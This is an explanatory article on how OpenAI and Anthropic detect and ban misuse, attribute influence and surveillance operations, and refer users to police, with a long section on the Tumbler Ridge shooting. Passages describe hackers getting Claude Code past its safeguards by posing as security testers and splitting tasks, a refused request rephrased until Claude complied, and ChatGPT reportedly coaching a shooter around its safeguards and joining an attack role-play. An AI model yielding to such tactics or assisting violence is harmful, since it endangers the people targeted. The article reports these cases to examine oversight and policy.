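Most flags concern one person, but OpenAI and Anthropic also employ investigators who look for organised groups among their users, such as spies, propagandists and criminal gangs, and publish some of what they find. Security companies call this work threat intelligence. The published cases are the best public evidence of what developers do with the conversations they can see.

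### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes six steps. The team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, attributes it to somebody if the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves the company's safeguards and shares what it learned.

An AI developer can get leads from inside or outside the company. Anthropic's detection systems found an Istanbul firm using Claude to run a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account that wrote propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about fake political posts in Kenya. All three cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

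Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but they shared hosting that Anthropic traced to a single account. The sites had also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which helped link them. Investigators can also recognize some groups because they paste the same standing instructions into hundreds of sessions. A shared payment card would be another link.

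A single clue of this kind may prove little. For example, Anthropic noticed that two linked Chinese operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location by sending traffic through another computer. But thousands of unrelated customers may share one exit point.

Users often identify themselves in what they write to a model. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of users who revealed their security precautions by asking ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Investigators have to read the conversations because network data alone would not have shown these admissions.

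When investigators name a culprit, they usually say how sure they are. Anthropic had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It had only low confidence that a person recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. Analysts could reasonably disagree about these judgements.

After Anthropic bans a group, it builds new detectors based on the group's habits in case the group returns. Anthropic also gives other companies "indicators", such as web domains, internet addresses and social media account names, which they can search for on their own systems.

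### A protest monitor, a hacking campaign and a fake institute

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, picked out calls to protest about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that their reports had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. They also had it translate announcements of protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. OpenAI thought the accounts probably came from China, partly because the users wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese office hours.

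OpenAI banned them under rules against "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", according to an Axios report copied in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI could not confirm that the tool did what the pitches claimed or that anyone had used it. The code OpenAI saw mostly relied on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. The bans therefore deprived the developers of some help with their code and sales pitches, but could not disable the tool.

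In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a handful of them. They told Claude they worked for security firms that were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

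The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic. Over the next ten days, its staff mapped the operation, using Claude to analyse the data. They banned accounts as they found them, notified some of the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This attack supports the argument for monitoring much better than the advertising spam that Anthropic had reported earlier, because it was serious and a system that judged each request separately would probably have missed it.

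On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank whose rankings of countries by "sovereignty" favoured Russia. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute and told it to remove any sign that the author was Russian. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.

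The investigators went well beyond OpenAI's own records. They studied the institute's website, although ChatGPT had not written the articles on it, and found that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Most of the posts had few readers. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences or in article submissions. It could not tell how they were connected to the Russian users, and it sensibly did not name them, because they may have thought they were working for a real think tank.

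### Governments that used Claude to watch people

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the most detailed evidence of state surveillance that any AI developer has published. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the operator's request, the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer checks for a warrant, and it can keep its data indefinitely. Anthropic banned the account, but Lakana 360 runs on the customer's own computers with other AI models.

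Anthropic linked several accounts to police and state security bodies in China. Claude refused to write one user's weekly report on suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual teaching its staff to use AI for such work.

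Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units. One unit built a Firefox extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. The other analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 accounts run by opponents of the government and Iranians abroad.

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making surveillance cheaper but had done little to change whom governments target. He added that some banned users had moved to models they could run themselves. Publicly exposing a system may still help after a ban has failed, because Malians can now ask their government about one it had not announced.

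Anthropic found all this by reading political material. Its investigators had to see which dissidents users asked about, what they called Taiwan's government and which side they wanted their posts to help. The investigators classified operations by the party or government they favoured, such as Bangladesh's Awami League or the government of the Central African Republic. An intelligence officer monitoring the opposition would read much the same material, but to find dissidents rather than the people watching them.

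People under government surveillance can also lose some privacy to Anthropic. For example, a police officer might ask Claude to write a dossier on a Chinese dissident who has never used Claude. If Anthropic flags the conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. That log could help prove that the government spied on her, but it is also a second copy of the information the government collected.

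This risk is clearest in a case where Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group that opposes the country's repressive government. The users had made Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. They also compiled profiles of people in Iran that included their arrest histories. Banning users for this kind of deception is easy to defend, but Anthropic's investigators had seen, and perhaps stored, a record of who inside Iran had been talking to whom, which Iran's security services would very much like to have.

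### Attributions that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to posts published by Russian state media, and anyone can compare the two. It also linked a surveillance platform to a company called S2T, and its findings about the platform fit an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. Outsiders cannot repeat the investigation, however, because they cannot see the conversations or the network data.

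The 2025 espionage report requires the most trust from readers. Anthropic blames the Chinese state but gives no evidence, and it publishes no indicators that other security researchers could test. It may have had a good reason, since explaining the attribution could teach the hackers what to hide next time, but readers cannot tell how strong the attribution is.

OpenAI shared some of its evidence in the Peer Review case. The time zone and language evidence is weaker than it seems, because Taiwan, Singapore and Perth share Beijing's time zone, and many people in Taiwan and Singapore write in Chinese. The content of the requests points much more strongly to the Chinese state, but someone could fake that too.

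Outside confirmation is not always independent either. All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the Central African Republic, and Anthropic then cited the project's reporting as confirmation of who was involved. If the project had been wrong at the start, its later agreement would not have revealed the mistake.

OpenAI's investigators can also see connections that nobody else can. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said it had linked a set of tweets to a set of web articles only because it could see how their authors used AI. This access is a good reason for developers to investigate, but outsiders, who lack it, have no way to test the link.

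### Which operations become public

Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, so they are not a representative sample. They also extend beyond America's rivals. The September report accuses officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, of running a covert campaign and describes an operation to inflate the popularity of Malaysia's sitting prime minister.

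Even so, developers have reasons to take more interest in some culprits than in others. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it shares its findings partly to support "U.S. and allied governments". In its September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI labs of trying to extract Claude's abilities to improve their own models. They include Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The accusation may well be true, but Anthropic competes with these companies and benefits if governments believe it.

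The companies' rules could also skew which accounts they investigate. Someone in Russia who uses ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rules whatever he asks it, because he has to disguise his location. An American police analyst who asks ChatGPT to summarise protesters' posts hasn't committed that violation and may never attract an investigator's attention.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. A comparable table for political cases could help readers judge investigations by showing how many accounts investigators examined in each country, how many they cleared and how many they banned. It would still leave out surveillance that nobody noticed. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) reports that ChatGPT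 gave substantive guidance on 33 of 55 plain requests for help with surveillance.

### Political work that only looks like an influence operation

Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public debate "with the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence". Some of its cases plainly fit this definition, including that of the user in Bangladesh who boasted that "no one knows the news is fake".

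In the Kenyan case, one user asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy secretary for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was splitting up before the 2027 election. The user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, and used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, did not identify the user, and judged that the posts had reached no real audience.

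Faking public support is deceptive, and Anthropic had good grounds for the ban. But a party volunteer who asks for 50 sample posts for real supporters to adapt could leave almost the same log. The volunteer and the Kenyan user differ in who posts the tweets and under what name. The posting happens outside Claude, so Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to learn about it.

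Ordinary commercial work can look suspicious too. In a 2025 account of a Russian operation called Stop News, OpenAI noted that the users had produced both political material and advertisements for businesses. It considered this mix consistent with a company that runs covert campaigns for hire. Many honest agencies also have both political and commercial clients, although OpenAI already knew of this operation from the year before.

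When companies share tips, they can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had apparently returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Anthropic then made its own inquiries, which reduces the risk of repeating a mistake, but an investigator who starts with a rival's accusation is more likely to find what it describes. If both companies wrongly ban someone, that person loses access to two of the most capable AI systems and may not know that the decisions were connected.

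Anthropic can also ban someone for lawful campaigning without getting any facts wrong, because its rules forbid some of it. Its published totals for bans and appeals combine all kinds of violations, so they don't show how often it wrongly bans people for political work.

### What governments receive

Anthropic tells governments what it has learned "when relevant" or "where appropriate", but does not define either phrase. In the espionage case, it notified "relevant authorities" but did not say which country they belonged to or what it gave them. OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute doesn't mention sharing anything with a government.

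The harm that sharing can do depends on what a developer hands over. A list of fake websites reveals little about anyone uninvolved, but a full transcript from the Chinese police cases could give another government the names of dissidents, with notes on their families and weaknesses. Anthropic often says that it shared indicators, which suggests the narrower kind of disclosure, but it has also said that it shared "intelligence", a vague term that could cover either kind.

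It also matters which government a developer informs. Anthropic says the firm behind the Malaysian platform had sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no sign that the firm got one. A developer that reports such a platform to the local authorities may be alerting one of the platform's customers. If it tells only the US government, Malaysians may reasonably ask why a foreign government knows more about their election than they do.

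Some people would want a developer to share more, including the organisers of the Vancouver march, who had a strong interest in knowing that a Chinese security bureau had asked for their route. Anthropic does not say whether it warned them or the Canadian police. A published rule could require developers to warn people under surveillance when it is safe, and to remove those people's details before giving the evidence to an agency. Separate rules apply when a developer reports a dangerous individual to the police or when a court demands its records.

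### Tools for other companies and for the police

Developers also give other organisations tools for finding abuse. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier that detects child sexual abuse in images. Unlike hash matching, it analyses an image's content, so it can catch new images. It separately flags images that appear to be AI-generated. NCMEC helped to train and test it.

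OpenAI's early tests suggest that its new image classifier would give reviewers 48% fewer images to look at while finding about as many abusive images as the company's existing tool. *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (Kumari) describes these tests as internal evaluations. OpenAI also says that each flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse, but this is the same result restated. If the new tool flags 52 images where the old one flagged 100, and both find the same abusive images, each new flag is 1.92 times as likely to be correct.

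Three companies also tested the classifier, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives their results. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the images flagged with high confidence were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The rest may have included mistakes, borderline images or users whom the company only warned. A company that banned everyone the classifier flagged would probably punish many innocent people.

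OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. They must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST is a project that makes free safety software, including Coop, which lets small companies do both. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports that OpenAI will not give the classifier to individual developers who have no training in reviewing such material.

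These conditions make the classifier fairly hard to repurpose. It recognises one kind of picture, and customers use it through OpenAI's API, so they cannot change it and OpenAI can cut off their access. But Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child-safety event where OpenAI also helped companies try gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier they can download. A company that learns to run it to protect children can later give it a policy for finding other kinds of content.

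OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. Abusers often move between services, so a warning from one company can protect children on another. Sharing signals can also spread a false accusation to services where the accused person has done nothing suspicious.

The tools OpenAI is offering police would be easier to repurpose than the image classifier. Specialist child-protection units in the United States will get an AI tool that reads long chat logs and records obtained through legal process. It can suggest connections between people or cases and build timelines with links to the evidence. This could save officers weeks of work and spare them from seeing some of the abuse. But these tasks aren't specific to child abuse, so an officer could load a protest group's messages and ask who organises its marches,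 much as the Chinese and Iranian users asked Claude to map dissidents.

The main protection is control over who may use the tool and for what purpose. Agencies need authorisation, and The Indian Express (2026) reports that programme administrators will manage access. American police would also usually need legal process to get private messages from a company. If an authorised officer used the tool on protesters anyway, OpenAI could find out only by monitoring the police.

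## When AI developers report users to the police

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about mental health, that it might report some users to the police. According to the post, a small team reviewed the conversations of people who seemed to be planning to hurt others. If the team found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to law enforcement. The company did not refer people who talked about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

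The disclosure angered many people, Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. It also left out practical details. The German technology site heise online had asked whether OpenAI scanned everyone's chats, including those of paying customers who had refused to let the company train on them, but had not received an answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The site also could not tell whether OpenAI would call the police where the user lived or where the company was based.

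### The account that OpenAI did not report

Two months before that post, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account of a 17-year-old in British Columbia who had spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed what she wrote, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Employees who thought she might attack someone wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it, according to Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company banned her account but said it went no further because it had not found "credible or imminent planning", Global News reports.

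On 10 February 2026 she shot dead eight people and then killed herself. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* gives the number killed as nine, which is correct only if it includes her. After the shootings, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account to get round the ban, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

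OpenAI's staff had been arguing about such cases since at least the summer of 2025. Mint describes a meeting at which employees from several departments went through about ten cases to work out when to call the police. The investigators wanted to report far more people than the 15 to 30 a year that OpenAI typically referred. The legal team wanted to give users more privacy, a view that chief executive Sam Altman reportedly shared. The company pointed out that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family.

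OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT went along with the role-play. As far as OpenAI's employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

This account comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom may have lost the argument and want to show they were right. If the account is accurate, OpenAI treated two similar teenagers very differently, and neither the teenagers nor their schools could have predicted which one it would report.

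British Columbia's government later claimed in a lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, could have prevented the killings. That may be true, but the RCMP already knew a good deal about the shooter. Officers had visited her home several times because of her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A call from OpenAI might have made the police more reluctant to return the guns, or they might have filed it and done nothing. American prosecutors say she discussed the attack with a man in Washington state from November 2025, five months after the ban, so she may not have had a definite plan in June.

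The case still shows why a company might report someone whose messages are inconclusive. The police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, and OpenAI knew about the fantasies, but nobody had both sets of facts until after the shooting.

### Looser criteria

OpenAI explained its new rules on 26 February in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. It said it had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user might be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means or timing in ChatGPT. Under these criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

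According to the letter, OpenAI had changed the criteria "several months ago", but Global News reports that the company would not say exactly when. If OpenAI changed them in the autumn of 2025, it had a rule under which it should have reported the shooter while she was still preparing, but apparently did not apply that rule to accounts it had already banned.

Solomon asked OpenAI to review old cases, and in March he said that Altman had agreed to check previously flagged accounts against the new criteria and report any that met them to the RCMP. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. A review would be reasonable after such a disaster, but it would also mean that OpenAI could report someone in 2026 for words it had decided not to report in 2025.

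This is a clear example of repurposing by lowering the threshold for action. OpenAI had an understandable reason, and many people think it should have lowered the threshold sooner.

OpenAI's public wording also changed. In August 2025, it wrote that it "may refer" cases involving "serious physical harm". In its April 2026 statement, it wrote that "we notify" the police about an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", dropping the words "serious physical". The omission could just be loose drafting, since the whole statement is about violence. The meaning of "imminent" is harder to pin down once a user need not mention timing. Reviewers could infer imminence from other signs, such as a farewell message, but OpenAI has not published a list of what counts.

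### Two hundred referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that rate it would make at least 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 a year that the Wall Street Journal had reported.

The comparison is rough. The older figure comes from insiders and the newer one from the company, and they may not count the same things. ChatGPT also gained users in the meantime, and some of the 200 referrals may have come from a review of old cases. But the looser criteria and the fear of another Tumbler Ridge probably explain most of the 27-fold increase.

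OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out:

- which countries and agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compared with earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations it came from.

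OpenAI also gave no figure for mistaken reports. This would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI may never hear that the police visited someone and found nothing. Even if it does, the visit itself may have prevented an attack. But the company could at least publish how often the police replied that they saw no threat.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with data from the second half of 2026. The company says it will share "meaningful findings", which it will select itself, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans.

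### What happened to people whom companies reported

OpenAI supported its claim about violent plots with links to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazil held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

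The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious omission. In Texas, ChatGPT reportedly spent hours helping a teenager imagine a shooting. Someone who read only the teenager's messages could not tell whether he had proposed each step or was answering a chatbot that kept the story going. OpenAI faces lawsuits over what ChatGPT tells violent users, and the replies could embarrass it, so investigators should not have to rely on the company to choose which half of a conversation they see.

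The farmer cannot be one of the 200 people in OpenAI's total for the third quarter. He left jail on 13 August after 54 days, so he was jailed around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began. His case may be a good example of what referrals can achieve, since a child may have been in danger, but no court has yet established that a child was.

The other story was a Florida television station's report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Cyberstalking may involve threats of violence, but OpenAI did not explain what violent plot it had disrupted there.

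Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Florida charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony.

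The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary", and she apparently did not know that Anthropic's staff could read it. Writing violent thoughts in a paper diary does not normally threaten anyone, because nobody else sees them. A court may have to decide whether she made a threat or only wrote down a thought that Anthropic then read. The police can visit someone, judge that she is dangerous and get her help without treating her words as a crime. If they charge people for what they type, other users who have violent thoughts they don't want to act on will have a strong reason not to mention them.

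### Why even a very accurate system reports innocent people

ChatGPT has roughly 1.2 billion users. Suppose that one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence, and that a detector catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,188 people who are planning violence and about 1.2 million who are not, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

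Human reviewers then look at all of these people. At ten minutes each, this takes 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people. Even if the reviewers recognise every real planner and clear 99.9% of the innocent people, they still pass about 1,200 innocent people to the police, along with the 1,188 planners, so about half of the people the company reports have done nothing wrong.

The result depends heavily on the invented figures, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

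| Assumption | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,188 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Only one user in ten million plans violence | 119 | 1,200 | 91% |
| Reviewers clear 99% of the innocent | 1,188 | 12,000 | 91% |
| Reviewers also clear half of the planners by mistake | 594 | 1,200 | 67% |

Real reviewers would probably do worse than those in the original example. The detector has already removed the people who sound harmless, so the innocent people left are those who sound most dangerous, such as crime novelists and teenagers with violent fantasies. Reviewers would be likely to misjudge the same people the software did.

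OpenAI might report only the clearest cases and miss many others, so the example does not show that half of its referrals are mistaken. At 800 referrals a year, it would report about one user in 1.5 million, and nobody outside the company knows how many real planners there are.

It is also unclear who counts as innocent. The Texas teenager has not attacked anyone, so a report meant to predict a shooting would have been a false alarm. Many parents at his school would still have wanted someone to check whether he had access to a gun. OpenAI can choose whom to report but cannot control what the police do next, and a false alarm that leads to a conversation with a counsellor is much easier to justify than one that leads to 54 days in jail.

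### Lawsuits that could create a duty

The victims' families began suing OpenAI in April 2026. British Columbia sued the company in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The AZB wrongly dates the province's suit to February, the month of the shooting. The province had just hired lawyers when Hitchins (2026) reported on the case on 7 July in *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*.

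The province accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and making a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It wants money, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province sued in California because "the decision not to report happened in California". Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* adds that a Canadian court would probably award much less. The families' lawyers claim that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". They haven't yet proved that motive, but the rise in referrals since then suggests that a looser reporting rule does bring in many more cases.

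In November, OpenAI asked the judge to throw out the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that the First Amendment should protect "conversations with AI" as it protects books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI had earlier refused to show the chats to the province, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Some of them became public anyway. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist found ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get round its safeguards.

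OpenAI has reasons not to release the records, including the privacy of other people the shooter may have mentioned. But Canadians are being asked to decide when a company should report a conversation, and they have seen only parts of the conversation that started the debate.

In October, the attorneys general of eight American states also sued OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves or others and helps them plan mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

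If the families or the province win because OpenAI failed to call the police, American AI companies will in effect have a duty to report users, even though no legislature has defined it. Their lawyers will have to guess what a jury might later consider a warning sign.

### Whether the law should require reports

In February, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened that the government would legislate if OpenAI did not make changes quickly. The Logic reported that ministers planned to use two new bills, one on privacy and one on online harms. In April, Solomon discussed the online harms bill but did not directly say whether it would cover chatbots, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He said that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report.

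Sharma has asked the federal government for a different measure, an amendment to the Criminal Code that would make AI companies accountable for crimes arising from their technology, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Such a law could punish a company whose chatbot helped a killer plan the crime, but it would not necessarily require the company to report a user whom its chatbot had refused to help.

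Van Dort, writing for a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a US legal framework for reporting serious online threats. The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material offers a possible model, because those reports go to a clearing house rather than straight to the police. The clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), reviews the reports and passes them to the right agency, according to OpenAI's 2025 child safety report. A similar body for threats could employ specialists, set one standard for every company and tell companies which reports were useful.

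A clearing house might struggle with the work, however. OpenAI sends NCMEC about 63,000 reports in an average quarter, roughly 300 times its 200 referrals about violence. Several of those reports may concern one user, but the difference suggests how large a mandatory system can become. An abuse image is also illegal whatever the sender intended, whereas a violent sentence may be a threat, a joke or fiction. And if an attack is imminent, the clearing house has little time to decide.

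Supporters of a legal duty to report can point to OpenAI's meeting in 2025. Without a law, a private company decided whom to report after a dispute between two departments, and the public learned about it from a newspaper. The company had to weigh lives against its users' privacy, its workload and its reputation. A legislature would have to debate the threshold for reporting openly, and courts could review it. The same rule would apply to smaller chatbot companies that might otherwise ignore threats.

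The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) understands the desire to hold someone responsible for Tumbler Ridge, but opposes making AI companies liable for failing to report what users write in private. He would rather require more transparency. Robert Diab, who teaches law at Thompson Rivers University, is more sympathetic to reporting. He thinks AI models may be able to detect signs of a crime and that developers could prevent violence by telling the police. But he warns that if developers reported every suspicious message, false alarms would overwhelm the people reviewing the reports.

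Matthew Trail, a legal scholar at Goethe University in Germany, worries about using chatbots to predict crimes and questions whether companies should collect more personal data to improve the predictions. A duty to report users would push companies to collect more. If a court blamed a company for failing to identify a user who went on to kill someone, the company would want to know whether its other worrying users owned guns or had been in hospital, and it would then have a file on each of them.

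A duty to report could also make people less willing to ask for help. The AZB mentions an Australian study which found that children may be more comfortable telling a chatbot about sexual abuse than telling a responsible adult. Some of those children would want the police to come, but others would say nothing if they thought that would happen. OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument in cases involving suicide. In 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, and in April 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults choose someone for it to contact when they need support.

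A narrow legal duty to report would probably be better than leaving the matter to juries. The law could limit the duty to credible threats to kill or seriously injure people, protect companies that honestly mistook a harmless user for a dangerous one or the reverse, and require them to send the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies. Even then, companies would report too many people if the law punished them only for missing threats.

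### From violence to protest

None of the referrals described above concerned a protest. OpenAI's threshold is about harm to people, and trained staff apply it. They would report someone for protesting only if they misread the threshold, or if OpenAI or a government changed it.

Reviewers could easily misread some cases. Suppose a climate campaigner asks ChatGPT how to cut through a coal mine's fence and stop the conveyor belt. She plans to damage property but not to hurt anyone. OpenAI's policies prohibit damaging property, so the company could ban her. Under the 2025 wording, which required "serious physical harm to others", a reviewer would have little reason to call the police. Under the 2026 wording, a cautious reviewer might consider the workers near the conveyor and decide that there was a "risk of harm to others".

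Angry talk about politicians is another difficult case. In its April statement, OpenAI begins by listing mass shootings and "threats against public officials" among the dangers it wants to prevent. Officials need protection from real threats, but people also say that a minister should be hanged when they only mean that they dislike his budget. Someone who is only ranting usually names a target but doesn't mention means or timing. Those are two of the details that OpenAI no longer requires, so reviewers have less to help them tell a rant from a plan.

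The country that receives the report matters as much as the wording. OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer reached his government through the FBI. Brazil has independent courts, and his lawyer could challenge the evidence. In a country where the police treat opposition organisers as terrorists, the same kind of referral could give them a critic's name and evidence of his anger. OpenAI told BetaKit that it was improving how its systems "account for country and community context", which could mean recognising local slang or recommending the right crisis line, but could also mean adopting local ideas about who is dangerous.

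A legal duty to report would give governments a simpler way to get protesters reported. Once companies had staff and software for reporting threats to life, a parliament could extend the duty to threats to "critical infrastructure" or "public order" by amending a definition. The companies could no longer refuse by saying that they did not do that kind of work, much as BT could not after it built Cleanfeed.

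Watching a whole population this way would take so many reports that outsiders would probably notice the increase, for instance from 200 a quarter to 20,000. Suppressing a movement would take far fewer reports. If a government persuaded OpenAI to report 50 protest organisers, those reports could go unnoticed within the company's present total, because it publishes no breakdown of its referrals by country or type of threat.

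## How states and courts obtain records of AI conversations

A government that fails to persuade OpenAI to report protest organisers may still be able to compel it to hand over their chats, because OpenAI can decline to make a referral but cannot lawfully ignore a valid warrant. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of such demands held by the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on privacy and free expression. The technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy said there that what a government can get depends on what the company keeps and whether it can link the data to a particular user. He added that an AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials, which gives governments more to ask for.

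### The main routes in American law

The table lists the main ways that authorities and litigants get records from an AI company in the United States. The last column is mostly based on OpenAI's published policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also promises to notify users, with similar exceptions.

| Route | What it can obtain | What the requester must show | Who decides | Whether the user learns of it |
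|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Name, email address, payment and login details | Relevance to an investigation | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury; a judge only if someone objects | Yes, beforehand, unless the law forbids it |
| Court order for records | Other account records, but not conversations under OpenAI's policy | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | A judge | Yes, beforehand, unless the law forbids it |
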